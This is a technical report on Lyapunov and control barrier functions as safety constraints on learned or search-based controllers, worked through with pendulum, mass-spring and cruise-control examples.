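# Non-increasing potential functions as a limit on optimisers in safety-critical control

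## What do stability, safety and optimisation mean in control?

In control engineering, a potential function is a single number computed from the state of a machine at an instant, such as its mechanical energy. If the number cannot increase while the machine runs, the machine cannot reach any state with a higher number than its present one. An engineer can know this without predicting where the machine will go. The Russian mathematician Aleksandr Lyapunov developed the idea in his doctoral thesis of 1892. Engineers classically use it to prove that a machine will settle down under a given controller.

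Potential functions have a second use in machines that take their commands from a neural network or a numerical search, as many now do. The designers of such a controller choose its objective but never see most of the commands it will send. A rule that lets a command through only if the potential does not rise can apply to this controller as well as to a hand-written one, because the rule depends on the machine and the command, not on where the command came from.

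### State, input and feedback

The state of a machine, written x, is the set of variables that describe it at an instant. The input, u, is the command that goes to its actuators (motors, brakes, valves), and U is the set of commands those actuators can carry out. Take a pendulum with a motor at the pivot. Its state has two parts, the angle θ from hanging straight down and the angular velocity ω, and its input is the motor's torque. In units where mass, length and gravity all equal one, Newton's law gives

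dθ/dt = ω
dω/dt = −sin θ − bω + u

where b is the friction at the pivot. The input appears here only as an added term. Machines with this property are control-affine, and the general form is

dx/dt = f(x) + g(x)u

with f for the drift, meaning the motion under zero input, and g for the way the input pushes on each part of the state. For the pendulum f is (ω, −sin θ − bω) and g is (0, 1). The form is less special than it looks. Yu, in *Safety-Critical Control for Robots*, rewrites the standard equation for a robot arm in this way, and Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019), in *Control Barrier Functions*, a survey of safety-critical control, assume it throughout.

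A feedback controller is a rule u = k(x) that turns the current state into a command. Once an engineer has fixed the rule, the state determines the input, and the machine and controller form a closed loop, dx/dt = f(x) + g(x)k(x). An equilibrium is a state where dx/dt is zero, so a machine placed exactly there stays there. The pendulum has two equilibria when the motor is off, hanging at rest and balanced upright at rest, if we count angles a full turn apart as the same.

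### Lyapunov's theorem

The pendulum's energy, measured from its lowest value, is V = ½ω² + 1 − cos θ. It is zero when the pendulum hangs still, positive everywhere else, and 2 when the pendulum stands still at the top. The states that share one value of V form a level set, and the states with V at or below some value c form a sublevel set. Tedrake (2024), in *Underactuated Robotics*, the notes for a course at MIT, points out that a frictionless pendulum moves along a single level set of its energy. Friction changes this. With the motor off,

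dV/dt = ω·dω/dt + sin θ·dθ/dt = −bω²

which is never positive. Suppose somebody releases the pendulum from rest at 90 degrees, where V is 1. It can then never swing past 90 degrees on either side, and its speed can never exceed √2, since either would need more energy than it started with. Nobody had to solve the equations of motion to find this out, which is fortunate, because in practice they have no closed-form solution.

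For any smooth V the same calculation is the chain rule. The rate of change of V is its gradient multiplied by dx/dt, and putting in the control-affine form splits the result in two:

dV/dt = ∇V·f(x) + ∇V·g(x)u = L_fV + L_gV u

The symbols L_fV and L_gV are Lie derivatives, the rates at which V changes along f and along g. For the pendulum with its motor running, L_fV is −bω² and L_gV is ω, so dV/dt = −bω² + ωu. Friction removes energy, and the motor adds it whenever its torque acts in the direction the pendulum is moving. Anyone who knows the state and has a model of f and g can calculate how a proposed command would affect V before the motor carries it out.

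Lyapunov's theorem connects this rate to stability. An equilibrium is stable in Lyapunov's sense if, for any distance ε > 0, there is a distance δ > 0 such that every motion starting within δ of the equilibrium stays within ε of it forever. It is asymptotically stable if, in addition, motions that start close enough converge to it. The hanging position of a frictionless pendulum is stable but not asymptotically stable, because a small nudge makes the pendulum swing slightly and indefinitely.

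The theorem requires an equilibrium at x = 0 and a continuously differentiable function V, with V(0) = 0 and V(x) > 0 elsewhere in a region around the equilibrium. If dV/dt ≤ 0 throughout the region, V is a Lyapunov function and the equilibrium is stable. If dV/dt < 0 everywhere in the region except at the equilibrium, the equilibrium is asymptotically stable. A stricter condition, dV/dt ≤ −αV for some positive α, makes V shrink at least as fast as e^(−αt). When the input has not yet been chosen, V is a control Lyapunov function if some available input always gives a required rate of decrease. For digital controllers, which act in steps, the lecture slides of LTH, the engineering faculty at Lund, replace the derivative with the difference between successive steps, V(k+1) − V(k).

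According to course notes from Caltech, the method is attractive because it converts a dynamics problem into an algebraic one. One checks an inequality at every state instead of following every possible trajectory through time. There are still many states to check, and for most machines it is hard to find a V that satisfies the inequality.

### Why staying put is easier to prove than settling

Stanford's *Basic Lyapunov theory* (2009) proves in one line that a non-increasing V confines the motion. The value of V at time t equals its starting value plus the integral of dV/dt. Since dV/dt is never positive, neither is the integral, so V never exceeds its starting value and the state stays in the corresponding sublevel set. If that set is bounded, the motion is bounded too. Stability follows by choosing a sublevel set that fits inside the ε-ball, then a δ-ball that fits inside the sublevel set.

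Convergence requires more than a non-increasing V, since V could stop falling while the machine is still far from equilibrium. Strict decrease rules this out. Suppose V levelled off at some value c above zero. The state would then stay in the band between V = c and the starting level. Because that band is closed and bounded, dV/dt has a largest value on it, and strict decrease makes that value negative, say −a. V would then fall by at least a per unit of time and eventually drop below zero. Since V cannot be negative, c must be zero.

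The pendulum fails this test because its energy rate, −bω², is zero whenever ω is zero, which happens at the end of every swing as well as at rest. Joseph LaSalle showed that when V does not increase and the motion stays bounded, the state converges to the largest invariant set on which dV/dt = 0. An invariant set is one that a motion never leaves once inside. At the end of a swing, the pendulum is still only for an instant before gravity gives it speed again and friction resumes. It can remain at ω = 0 only at its two equilibria. A pendulum that starts with V below 2 cannot reach the top, so it must end up hanging down.

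With more energy than that, it could in principle come to rest balanced upright. This is very unlikely in practice, because the linearised equations at the top have one positive and one negative eigenvalue (Stephen F. Austin State University course notes, 2020), so almost any small departure grows. But the energy argument alone does not rule out that outcome, so a potential that never rises does not always determine where a machine comes to rest.

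LaSalle's argument also depends on the dynamics staying the same over time. LaSalle (1968), in *An Invariance Principle in the Theory of Stability*, gives the counterexample of a mass on a spring whose friction coefficient, 2 + e^t, grows without limit. Its energy never increases, but one of its motions is x = 1 + e^(−t), which approaches 1 instead of the equilibrium at 0 because the friction grows too fast for the spring to pull the mass back. A controller that keeps learning while it runs also makes the closed loop change over time, so the simple form of the argument does not apply to it without further work.

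LaSalle also notes that under his looser definition, which drops the requirement that V be positive away from the equilibrium, the function that equals zero everywhere counts as a Lyapunov function. This function never increases, but it gives no information.

### Safety and Nagumo's condition

In control theory, stability concerns where a machine ends up, while safety concerns where it never goes. Ames and colleagues trace the distinction to the computer scientist Leslie Lamport, who in 1977 introduced safety as the property that bad things do not happen in a program. Its counterpart, liveness, is the property that good things eventually happen. Ames and colleagues treat asymptotic stability as a kind of liveness and safety as forward invariance, meaning that a motion that starts inside a set stays inside it. This set, called the safe set, contains the states where a chosen function h is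 zero or positive.

Stability and safety do not imply each other. A pendulum released at 120 degrees will settle at the bottom, as stability theory predicts, but on its way it will hit anyone standing 45 degrees off the vertical. If a motor keeps it swinging between plus and minus 30 degrees forever, that bystander is safe even though the pendulum never settles. Yu writes in a textbook chapter that a controller which converges to a safe equilibrium eventually makes the machine safe, but that this may not be enough when there are sudden obstacles, moving objects or human users.

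Nagumo (1942) gave the basic test for forward invariance. As Ames and colleagues state it, the safe set is forward invariant if and only if dh/dt ≥ 0 at every state on its boundary, where h = 0. This means that the velocity at the boundary must point inwards or along it. Interior states need no check, since a continuous motion has to cross the boundary to get out. Mathematicians rediscovered the result several times, including around 1970 and, it seems, again in the 2000s, when researchers needed to verify systems that mix continuous motion with discrete switching.

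The equations must also have a unique solution from each starting state, and the gradient of h must not vanish on the boundary. The second condition is easy to overlook. Suppose the safe set is x ≥ 0, described by h = x³, and the state moves left at constant speed, dx/dt = −1. At the boundary dh/dt = −3x² = 0, so the inequality holds, yet the state leaves the safe set. If h = x describes the same set, dh/dt = −1 and the inequality fails.

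For a machine with inputs, *A Quadratic Program based Control Synthesis under Spatiotemporal Constraints and Non-vanishing Disturbances* (2020) gives the matching condition that at every boundary state, some u in U must satisfy L_fh + L_gh u ≥ 0. The pendulum shows how this can fail. Suppose the rule is that θ must not exceed 45 degrees, so that h is 45 degrees minus θ. At the boundary dh/dt is −ω, which does not depend on the torque, so if the pendulum arrives at 45 degrees with any outward speed, no motor can stop it in time. The angle limit therefore does not define a set that the machine can stay in. Friction alone keeps the pendulum within the sublevel set V ≤ 1 − cos 45° (about 0.29), which lies inside the angle limit and permits less speed the further out the pendulum is. Yu similarly notes that h may depend on velocity as well as position.

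Lyapunov's test constrains V at every state in a region, while Nagumo's, with h = c − V, constrains it only at states where V = c. Tedrake illustrates the difference with the one-dimensional system dx/dt = −x + x³ + α, where V = ½x² and α is a constant push of unknown size between −¼ and ¼. On the edge of the set V ≤ 1/3, V falls whatever the push, so the state never leaves the set. Inside it, at V = 1/32, a push near ¼ can make V rise. The set is therefore safe even though V is not non-increasing throughout it. Control barrier functions use this freedom inside the set by limiting how fast h may fall instead of forbidding it to fall.

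A set of states is *control invariant* if some input would keep the state inside it, and *forward invariant* if the controller in use does keep it there. Control invariance is a property of the machine, so it does not guarantee that a learned policy will choose a safe command, even if one exists at every state in the set. *To Do or Not to Do* (2026) sets out both notions, along with Nagumo's condition, to apply them to visuomotor policies, which learn from human demonstrations to turn camera images into robot movements.

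### Optimisers, and how much of their output gets through

In this report, an optimiser is anything that selects commands through a search whose results are scored against an objective written by its designers. Examples include a policy trained by reinforcement learning, in which a program adjusts a network to earn more reward, and a visuomotor policy fitted to demonstrations, whose objective is closeness to what the human did. An online planner is also an optimiser. During operation, it uses a model to compare many possible futures and sends the first command of the best one. The search may finish before deployment or repeat many times a second.

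Tedrake relates optimisation to Lyapunov's method through the cost-to-go, the total future cost from a given state under the best possible control. Along an optimal motion, the cost-to-go must fall at exactly the rate at which the machine incurs cost, at every state. Computing it means solving a partial differential equation that is often intractable. A Lyapunov function only has to decrease, and can do so at any rate. If the exact cost-to-go is known and the running cost is never negative, the cost-to-go can itself serve as a Lyapunov function. A perfect optimiser with a suitable cost would therefore come with a proof of stability. But trained networks and planners with limited computing time generally approximate the optimum, and the proof does not carry over to an approximation.

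Control papers rarely call such a component an optimiser. Ames and colleagues, like Yu, write of a *desired* controller. *Navigation in Unknown Environments Using Safety Velocity Cones* (2020) has a *nominal* controller, and a projection then corrects its command. Some papers call a controller "unverified" when nobody has proved it safe. These names all describe the component's place in the system, and the mathematics is the same whether the component is a neural network, a planner or a person with a joystick.

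They have no established word for how much freedom the optimiser keeps. This report uses the working term *optimiser exposure* for how far an optimiser's choices reach the actuators unaltered. Let the admissible set K(x) be the inputs in U that satisfy the chosen condition at state x. The exposure at x is then the share of U that lies in K(x).

Suppose the pendulum's motor can deliver any torque u between −1 and 1, b is 0.1, and the condition is that V must not rise. At ω = 1 this requires −0.1 + u ≤ 0, so torques from −1 to 0.1 are admissible and the exposure is 1.1 out of 2, or 55 per cent. When the pendulum is momentarily still, the exposure is 100 per cent, because torque on a stationary pendulum adds no energy at that instant. Without the condition, the exposure is 100 per cent at every state.

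This percentage is a crude measure because it counts all commands equally. A condition that removes 45 per cent of them may remove none or all of the commands the optimiser would otherwise send. The percentage also describes only one instant, while a planner that looks ahead can choose among the admissible commands based on the states they lead to.

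## How does a non-increasing potential limit an optimiser?

Fix the state x of a machine. The requirement that V must not rise then becomes

L_fV(x) + L_gV(x) u ≤ 0

where L_fV(x) is a number and L_gV(x) is a row of numbers, one for each actuator. Only u is still unknown, so this is a single linear inequality. With one motor, it cuts the line of possible torques at a point and keeps one side. With two motors the possible commands form a plane, and the inequality keeps everything on one side of a straight line. With more motors it keeps a half-space.

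Li, Sun and Weiland (2024), in *Unifying Controller Design for Stabilizing Nonlinear Systems with Norm-Bounded Control Inputs*, draw the half-space over a unit ball representing the commands the actuators can carry out. The admissible set K(x) is the overlap. L_gV sets the orientation of the half-space's boundary, and L_fV affects how far the boundary lies from the zero command. If V would stay constant with the actuators off, L_fV is zero and the boundary passes through u = 0. The inequality then excludes exactly half of any U that is symmetric about zero, however many motors the robot has. A robot with twelve motors still has a lot of freedom, because the inequality restricts its command along only one of twelve directions.

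The inequality does not include the optimiser's objective, so two optimisers with opposite goals have the same K(x) in the same state. When L_gV is zero, the inequality does not depend on u, so it allows either every command or none.

### The energy rule on a mass and spring

A unit mass on a unit spring behaves like the pendulum when its swings are small and it has no friction. Let x1 be the displacement from rest and x2 the velocity. A motor pushes the mass with a force u between −1 and 1:

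dx1/dt = x2
dx2/dt = −x1 + u

The energy is V = (x1² + x2²)/2, and its rate of change is

dV/dt = x1x2 + x2(−x1 + u) = x2u

The spring terms cancel because the spring only stores and releases energy. If V must not rise, x2u must be zero or negative, so the motor may push only against the velocity. At the state (1, 0.5), the mass is one unit out and still moving outward, so the motor may use any force from −1 to 0, which is half of U.

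Suppose an optimiser is rewarded for large displacements and the mass starts at rest at x1 = 1. Without the energy rule, the optimiser can push in the direction of motion on every swing. Each half-swing then adds 2 to the amplitude, so the mass goes to −3, then to 5, then to −7. Under the rule, however large the reward, no permitted sequence of commands can produce a displacement greater than √(2V), which is 1 from that start and about 1.12 from (1, 0.5).

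The rule is much weaker at (1, 0), where the mass is momentarily still and, as with the pendulum, all of U remains. If the optimiser chooses u = 1, the motor exactly balances the spring and the mass stays at x1 = 1 for ever. It could park the mass in the same way at any displacement up to 1. Dry friction has this effect on a real spring, which can come to rest slightly stretched. (Barrier constraints can cause stalls too, usually next to an obstacle.)

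A continuous feedback cannot produce this particular stall. The energy rule requires u ≤ 0 when the velocity is slightly positive and u ≥ 0 when it is slightly negative, so by continuity the command must be zero at zero velocity. But a continuous feedback can leave the motor off, and the mass then oscillates forever at constant energy. In both the stall and the oscillation, the energy rule bounds the motion without forcing progress.

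One remedy is to keep the energy as the potential and restrict the choice of command. The Jurdjevic–Quinn method applies when V does not rise with the actuators off. It sets u = −L_gV, which for the mass is ordinary damping, u = −x2. Energy then falls at the rate x2², and LaSalle's argument gives convergence because the spring pulls the mass back whenever it stops away from the centre. According to *Control in finite and infinite dimension* (2023), engineers often use the method to stabilise satellites along an orbit. *Further Constructions of Control-Lyapunov Functions and Stabilizing Feedbacks* generalises the command to u = −ξ(x)L_gV, where ξ can be any positive function with a continuous derivative. An optimiser could choose ξ to set how hard the motor brakes at each state, but it could not turn the braking off. The result also requires a condition on the machine that rules out motions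 along which V stays constant and the motor has no effect on it. A limit on the motor also restricts how large ξ can be.

### Requiring progress

The other remedy is to demand that V fall at a minimum rate whenever the machine is away from its target. The rate is a function γ(V) that is zero when V is zero and strictly increasing, so V must fall quickly while it is large and may slow down near the target. V is a control Lyapunov function (CLF) if it is zero at the target, positive elsewhere, and at every state considered some command in U satisfies

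L_fV(x) + L_gV(x) u ≤ −γ(V(x))

K(x) is now the set of commands in U that satisfy this inequality. It is still the part of U that lies in a half-space, but γ(V) has shifted the half-space's boundary.

The main theorem, as Ames and colleagues state it, is that any Lipschitz continuous feedback whose command lies in K(x) at every state makes the target asymptotically stable. A feedback is Lipschitz continuous if its command changes by at most a fixed multiple of the change in the state. For convergence from every starting state, *Hybrid Lyapunov and Barrier Function-Based Control with Stabilization Guarantees* (Matias and Silvestre, 2025) also requires V to be proper. This means that V grows without limit in every direction, so all its sublevel sets are bounded.

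Under any such feedback, dV/dt ≤ −γ(V). Let z be a number that starts at the same value as V and obeys dz/dt = −γ(z). Then z falls towards zero, and V never exceeds z, because V falls at least as fast whenever the two are equal. V is zero only at the target, so the state must approach it. If γ(V) = V, the bound is V(t) ≤ V(0)e^(−t).

The word "any" makes the theorem useful for an unverified optimiser. The proof relies on each command lying in K(x), but not on why the optimiser chose it. V would stay below the same curve even if the optimiser's objective were to keep the machine as far from the target as possible.

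Sontag, in *Stability and Stabilization*, points out that the same idea appears in proofs that a computer program terminates. If a non-negative whole number decreases on every pass through a loop, the loop must end, whatever else the program does.

The Lipschitz condition ensures that the equations of motion have exactly one solution. Neural networks with the usual activation functions satisfy it, but a planner that jumps between two plans when the state changes slightly does not. A digital controller holds each command until its next update, so V can rise between updates even if the command satisfied the inequality when the controller chose it.

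### What Artstein and Sontag proved

A CLF is a property of the machine and of V. It comes before any choice of controller, which raises the question of whether a suitable continuous feedback must exist once a CLF does. Artstein (1983), in *Stabilization with relaxed controls*, showed that for control-affine machines it must. The converse also holds, so a continuous stabilising feedback exists exactly when a smooth CLF does. (Strictly, the feedback may be discontinuous at the target itself.)

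Control-affine machines are special because their admissible commands at each state form a half-space, so any average of two admissible commands is also admissible. A command that works near one state can therefore blend gradually into one that works near the next, with every mixture along the way admissible.

Sontag gives an example where this fails because the input enters nonlinearly:

dx/dt = x[(u − 1)² − (x − 1)][(u + 1)² + (x − 2)]

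From x = 1, x moves towards zero only if u lies between −2 and 0, and from x = 2 only if u lies between 0 and 2. A continuous feedback would have to pass through u = 0 somewhere between these states, but u = 0 pushes x away from zero everywhere in between. At x = 1.5, the commands that move x towards zero form two separate intervals, and their average falls in the gap. The machine can reach zero from any starting point, but only with a discontinuous controller.

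Artstein's theorem established that a feedback exists without giving a formula for it. Sontag (1989), in *A 'universal' construction of Artstein's theorem on nonlinear stabilization*, supplied one. With a single input, and writing a for L_fV and b for L_gV, it is

k = −(a + √(a² + b⁴))/b

with k = 0 where b is zero. Substituting it gives dV/dt = −√(a² + b⁴), which is negative everywhere except at the target. The formula needs only two numbers at each state, so a controller can evaluate it almost instantly. It selects one command from the admissible set, and other designs select others. Curtis and Beard (2002), in *A graphical understanding of Lyapunov-based nonlinear control*, describe continuous CLF controllers in general this way, as continuous selections from a map that assigns a set of commands to each state. For restraining an optimiser the whole set matters more than any one selection,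 though an explicit formula is handy as a command to fall back on.

Artstein's theorem also rules out a smooth CLF for some common machines. Sontag's example is a shopping cart, which can roll forwards and backwards and turn but cannot slide sideways. Suppose it stands one unit to the side of its target, already facing the right way. If V is the squared distance from the target plus the squared heading error, neither driving nor turning changes V at that instant. The energy-style rule dV/dt ≤ 0 therefore allows every command there, while a rule that requires V to decrease allows none. No other smooth V would work as a CLF either, because no continuous feedback can stabilise the cart. The cart can still reach its target by manoeuvring, and Sontag proved that a potential with kinks exists for any machine that can reach its target in this way. The usual gradient calculation fails at those kinks.

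### A stricter rule for the same mass

For the mass and spring, replace the energy by

W = x1² + x1x2 + x2²

This is a close relative of a function that Sontag uses for the same machine. The middle term is positive when the mass is moving outward and negative when it is moving inward, so W is 1.75 at (1, 0.5) but only 0.75 at (1, −0.5), although the energy is the same at both. Its rate of change is

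dW/dt = (2x1 + x2)x2 + (x1 + 2x2)(−x1 + u)
= x2² − x1² + (x1 + 2x2)u

Now require dW/dt ≤ −W. Moving everything except the input term to the right gives

(x1 + 2x2)u ≤ −x1x2 − 2x2²

The right-hand side equals −x2(x1 + 2x2), so the condition simplifies to

(x1 + 2x2)(u + x2) ≤ 0

u must be at most −x2 when x1 + 2x2 is positive, and at least −x2 when x1 + 2x2 is negative. Damping, u = −x2, satisfies the rule with equality everywhere.

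At (1, 0.5), x1 + 2x2 is 2, so the motor must push with u ≤ −0.5, which leaves the interval from −1 to −0.5, a quarter of U. At (1, 0) the rule requires u ≤ 0, which rules out the command u = 1 that held the mass in place. Holding the mass still at any displacement x1 takes a force of x1, and the rule would then require x1² ≤ 0, so the mass can rest only at the centre.

| State (x1, x2) | Energy must not rise | W must fall at rate W or faster |
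|---|---|---|
| (1, 0.5) | u ≤ 0, 50% of U | u ≤ −0.5, 25% of U |
| (1, 0) | any u, 100% | u ≤ 0, 50% |
| (1, −0.4) | u ≥ 0, 50% | u ≤ 0.4, 70% |
| (0, 1.2) | u ≤ 0, 50% | none, 0% |

At (1, −0.4), the rule on W is the more permissive of the two. The mass is moving inward there, and the rule lets the motor speed it up with u = −1, which adds energy but lowers W. So changing the potential changes which commands count as moving in the wrong direction, as well as tightening or loosening the limit on the optimiser.

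The percentages can mislead at states where x1 + 2x2 = 0. The motor has no immediate effect on W there, and W falls at exactly the required rate, so every command is admissible. But u must be at most −x2 on one side of this line and at least −x2 on the other, so a continuous feedback must equal −x2 on the line itself. Matias and Silvestre define a CLF with a strict inequality, which they say makes it possible to prove that controllers based on optimisation are Lipschitz continuous. Requiring dW/dt ≤ −W doesn't meet that definition, because the two sides are equal on the line. Requiring only dW/dt ≤ −W/2 would meet it and give a continuous feedback some choice of command near the line. No motor, however strong, could meet a requirement faster than W, because force doesn't change dW/dt on the line.

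### Where the motor is too weak

The last row of the table shows a state where no command passes, because the rule requires u ≤ −1.2 and the motor can go no lower than −1. This happens wherever x2 > 1 and x1 + 2x2 > 0, and in the mirror-image region where x2 < −1 and x1 + 2x2 < 0.

Li and colleagues prove a general test for a U that is a ball of radius 1. The command that lowers V fastest points directly against L_gV and contributes −‖L_gV‖ to V's rate of change, where the bars denote length. Some command therefore satisfies the CLF condition exactly when ‖L_gV‖ is at least L_fV + γ(V). If each motor has its own limit, U is a box, and the length is replaced by the sum of the absolute values of L_gV's entries, each multiplied by its motor's limit. *Formal Verification of Control Lyapunov-Barrier Functions for Safe Stabilization with Bounded Controls* (2025) covers both shapes. Sontag's original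 formula does not account for such limits. Applied to W at (1, 0.5), it gives u ≈ −1.66, which the motor cannot produce. A later version by Lin and Sontag divides the command by 1 + √(1 + b²) and gives about −0.51.

K(x) must contain a command at every state the optimiser can steer the machine to, not just at the starting state. Starting in a sublevel set of W where the rule can always be met ensures this, because W never rises and so the mass cannot leave the set. For a given velocity x2, the smallest possible W is ¾x2², at x1 = −x2/2. So if W is at most ¾, the speed is at most 1 and the motor is always strong enough.

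Both example states lie outside this set, with W equal to 1.75 and 1. But as *Convex synthesis and verification of control-Lyapunov and barrier functions with input constraints* (2022) explains, such a sublevel set is an inner approximation of the states from which the controller can reach its goal, so the controller may still reach its goal from a state outside it. Suppose W is at most 1 and the velocity has just reached 1. Then x1 must lie between −1 and 0, and the only admissible command is u = −1. The acceleration, −x1 − 1, is zero or negative, so the velocity does not go above 1. By symmetry, it does not go below −1 either. The motor can therefore always comply when the mass starts from (1, 0).

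If the system starts at (1, 0.5), the rule forces W below 1 within 0.56 units of time. The spring and motor together cannot bring the mass to a speed of 1 in either direction in that time, so the motor can satisfy the rule from this starting point too. After 5 units of time, W is at most 1.75e^(−5), or about 0.012, and the mass is within 0.13 of the centre, whatever the optimiser's objective.

This kind of hand calculation soon becomes impractical with more actuators and constraints. *Feasible Space Monitoring for Multiple Control Barrier Functions* (2023) proposes tracking the volume of the commands that satisfy all the constraints and limiting how fast that volume may change. Optimiser exposure is this volume as a share of U.

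### What the optimiser can still choose

Both rules confine the machine to the sublevel set in which it starts. A rule that forces a decrease also shrinks that set over time, so the machine can never return to a state it has left. This severely restricts any machine with a repetitive job. For example, a robot arm that carries parts back and forth between two benches could not complete one round trip under a fixed CLF.

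Within the sublevel set, the potential does little to restrict the route. Under the energy rule, an optimiser that starts with the mass at rest at x1 = 1 can reach every state with energy up to ½, by braking until the energy matches that of the target state and then coasting to it. If something fragile stands at x1 = −0.8, the rule allows the mass to hit it at any speed up to 0.6, because no term in the energy refers to the object.

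The rule on W also leaves an optimiser free to waste power. Suppose the optimiser earns reward for using electricity. It can push with u = −1 whenever x1 + 2x2 is positive and with u = 1 whenever that sum is negative. Both commands are admissible as long as the speed is at most 1. The mass still settles on schedule, but the motor switches rapidly between full force in opposite directions. This switching is not Lipschitz continuous, so the theorem as stated excludes it, but a steep continuous version satisfies every condition and also wastes a lot of power.

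The limit covers only quantities that appear in V. Suppose the controller commands a second motor that turns a camera, and V does not depend on the camera's angle. The entry of L_gV for that motor is then zero at every state, so the inequality does not restrict where the optimiser points the camera.

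## Why do barrier functions let the potential rise?

The obvious potential for keeping a machine inside a safe set, where h ≥ 0, is V = −h. If V never rises, the machine never leaves the set, but h can also never fall, even when the machine is far from the edge. Ames, Xu and colleagues (2016), in *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems*, object that this stops the machine from crossing any level set of h towards the edge, when it only needs to be stopped at the boundary, h = 0.

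Their main example is adaptive cruise control, which holds a set speed on an open road and slows the car behind slower traffic. A rule of thumb says that the gap in metres should be at least half the speedometer reading in km/h. With the gap D in metres and the car's speed v in metres per second, this gives

h = D − 1.8v

Suppose the car is doing 18 m/s, the car in front holds a steady 10 m/s and the gap is 150 m. The rule of thumb asks for only 32.4 m, so h is 117.6. If we ignore drag and treat the car's acceleration a as the input,

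dh/dt = (10 − v) − 1.8a = −8 − 1.8a

Requiring dh/dt ≥ 0 therefore means a ≤ −4.4 m/s², so the car must brake hard even though the gap ahead is nearly five times what it needs. If the controller brakes exactly as hard as the rule requires, h stays at 117.6 and the car ends up following at 10 m/s, 135.6 m behind the car in front. A gap of 18 m would be enough at that speed, but the rule prevents the car from closing the extra distance.

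### From barrier certificates to the modern condition

The strict rule came from verification, where the goal is to prove that an already fixed controller is safe. A barrier certificate is a function B that is zero or negative at every starting state, positive at every unsafe state, and non-increasing along the system's motion. With B = −h, the last requirement becomes dh/dt ≥ 0. Nagumo's condition requires this only on the boundary, so imposing it everywhere may seem odd.

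The reason is computational. Kong, He and colleagues (2013) point out in *Exponential-Condition-Based Barrier Certificate Generation for Safety Verification of Hybrid Systems* that the stricter condition is convex, meaning that any weighted average of two functions that satisfy it also satisfies it. A computer can then search for B by semidefinite programming, an efficient kind of convex optimisation. A condition that applies only where B = 0 is not convex, because where it applies depends on B.

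Kong and colleagues kept the convexity but weakened the condition to

dB/dt ≤ λB

for a constant λ that the engineer picks in advance. Inside the barrier B is negative, so a negative λ makes the right-hand side positive and B may rise, though more and more slowly as it approaches zero. Setting λ = 0 gives back the old rule, and a positive λ is stricter still. *Barrier Certificates Revisited* (2013) relaxed the condition in a more general way, again without losing convexity.

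These certificates apply to machines without a free input. In 2007 Peter Wieland and Frank Allgöwer proposed the first control barrier function, but it still required that some input achieve dh/dt ≥ 0. In the 2019 survey, Ames and colleagues also mention that viability theory, the mathematics of keeping a controlled system within limits, had used dh/dt ≥ −h, an early precedent for the weaker rule.

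The modern condition replaces −h with a function that the engineer can choose:

dh/dt ≥ −α(h)

Here α is continuous and strictly increasing, with α(0) = 0. (The literature calls such a function *extended class K*, where "extended" means that it also covers negative h.) A function h is a control barrier function, or CBF, if at every state in a region containing the safe set some u in U satisfies

L_fh(x) + L_gh(x) u ≥ −α(h(x))

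As with a CLF, the inputs that satisfy the barrier condition ḣ ≥ −α(h) form the admissible set K(x). On the boundary of the safe set, α(h) is zero and the condition reduces to Nagumo's, ḣ ≥ 0. Further inside, h may fall, and faster where it is larger.

An earlier form of the CBF used a function B that goes to infinity at the edge of the safe set, such as B = 1/h, and required dB/dt ≤ γ/B for some positive constant γ. With B = 1/h, this condition becomes dh/dt ≥ −γh³, which is the condition on h with a particular choice of α. Very large values of B are awkward for an embedded computer, and B has no useful meaning outside the safe set. In the cruise-control simulations of the 2016 paper, Ames and colleagues also found that the form with h gave smoother acceleration. They describe this as limited experience, and suspect that B changes too steeply near the edge.

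### Why h never becomes negative

As in the CLF proof, we compare h with a quantity w that starts at the same value and satisfies dw/dt = −α(w). This quantity cannot become negative, because dw/dt is positive whenever w is negative. We still have to show that h never drops below w.

Konda, Ames and Coogan, in *Characterizing Safety*, do this by first comparing h with a number r that starts slightly lower than w and falls slightly faster:

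dr/dt = −α(r) − ε, with r(0) = w(0) − ε

for a small positive ε. At the start h is above r. Suppose they meet, and call the first such moment T. At T the two are equal, so α(h) = α(r), and

dh/dt ≥ −α(h) = −α(r) > dr/dt

So h is rising relative to r at T, which means it was below r just before T. That contradicts the choice of T as their first meeting, so they never meet, for any ε. As ε shrinks to zero, r approaches a solution of the equation for w, so h never falls below that solution, which is never negative.

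The proof is shorter when α(h) = γh. The derivative of h·e^(γt) is e^(γt)(dh/dt + γh), which the condition keeps at or above zero. So h·e^(γt) never decreases, and h(t) ≥ h(0)e^(−γt). The relaxed rule is therefore still a non-increase condition, but on −h·e^(γt) instead of −h. The exponential factor gives the machine room to move outwards.

### The safety theorem and its converse

The theorem, as given in the survey by Ames and colleagues, requires h to be a CBF on a region containing the safe set and its gradient not to vanish on the set's boundary. Any Lipschitz continuous feedback whose command lies in K(x) at every state then makes the safe set forward invariant. As in the CLF theorem, such feedback can come from an optimiser with any objective.

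The feedback also makes the safe set asymptotically stable, so a machine pushed out of it by noise or a modelling error will return. Outside the set, α(h) is negative and the condition forces h to rise. Suppose our car is travelling at 18 m/s with a gap of 30 m. Then h is −2.4 and, with α(h) = h, the car must brake at 5.8 m/s² or more, which is harder than it would on the edge of the set. So the old rule applies again outside the safe set, where −h has to fall.

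The 2016 statement lacked the gradient assumption, which the survey adds. Konda and colleagues use the earlier example, h = x³ and dx/dt = −1, to show what can go wrong without it. At every state in the safe set, dh/dt = −3h^(2/3), so the condition holds with equality for α(h) = 3h^(2/3), which is a legitimate choice there. Yet the state crosses the boundary at x = 0. Outside the safe set, h keeps falling where the condition requires it to rise, but checking only the safe set would not reveal this.

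If the condition does hold throughout a wider region, as in the proof above, the gradient no longer matters. Konda and colleagues also show that any locally Lipschitz α with α(0) ≤ 0 is enough, even if it is not increasing. This helps with a system such as dx/dt = x, where the set x ≥ 0 is forward invariant but a state that starts outside it moves further away. With h = x, no increasing α satisfies the condition outside the safe set, but α(h) = −h does.

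Suppose a safe set is compact (closed and bounded), the gradient of h does not vanish on its boundary, and some feedback keeps the machine inside. By the converse theorem, h is then a CBF on that set, so the new condition does not rule out any such set. The proof uses the fastest rate at which h falls under this feedback anywhere in the band 0 ≤ h ≤ r. This rate is finite because the set is compact. It never decreases as r grows, and by Nagumo's theorem it is zero or less when r is zero. Any class K function that is at least as large as this rate for every r can serve as α.

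The converse can fail when the safe set is not compact. Ames and colleagues give a counterexample in their 2016 paper, with dx1/dt = −x2/2 and dx2/dt = 1 − x1³. The safe set is the region on and above a parabola, where h = x2 − x1² is at least zero. Then dh/dt = 1 + x1h, which equals 1 on the parabola, so the motion never leaves the set. But along any curve of constant positive h, x1 can be arbitrarily negative, so h can fall arbitrarily fast and no α satisfies dh/dt ≥ −α(h) throughout the set.

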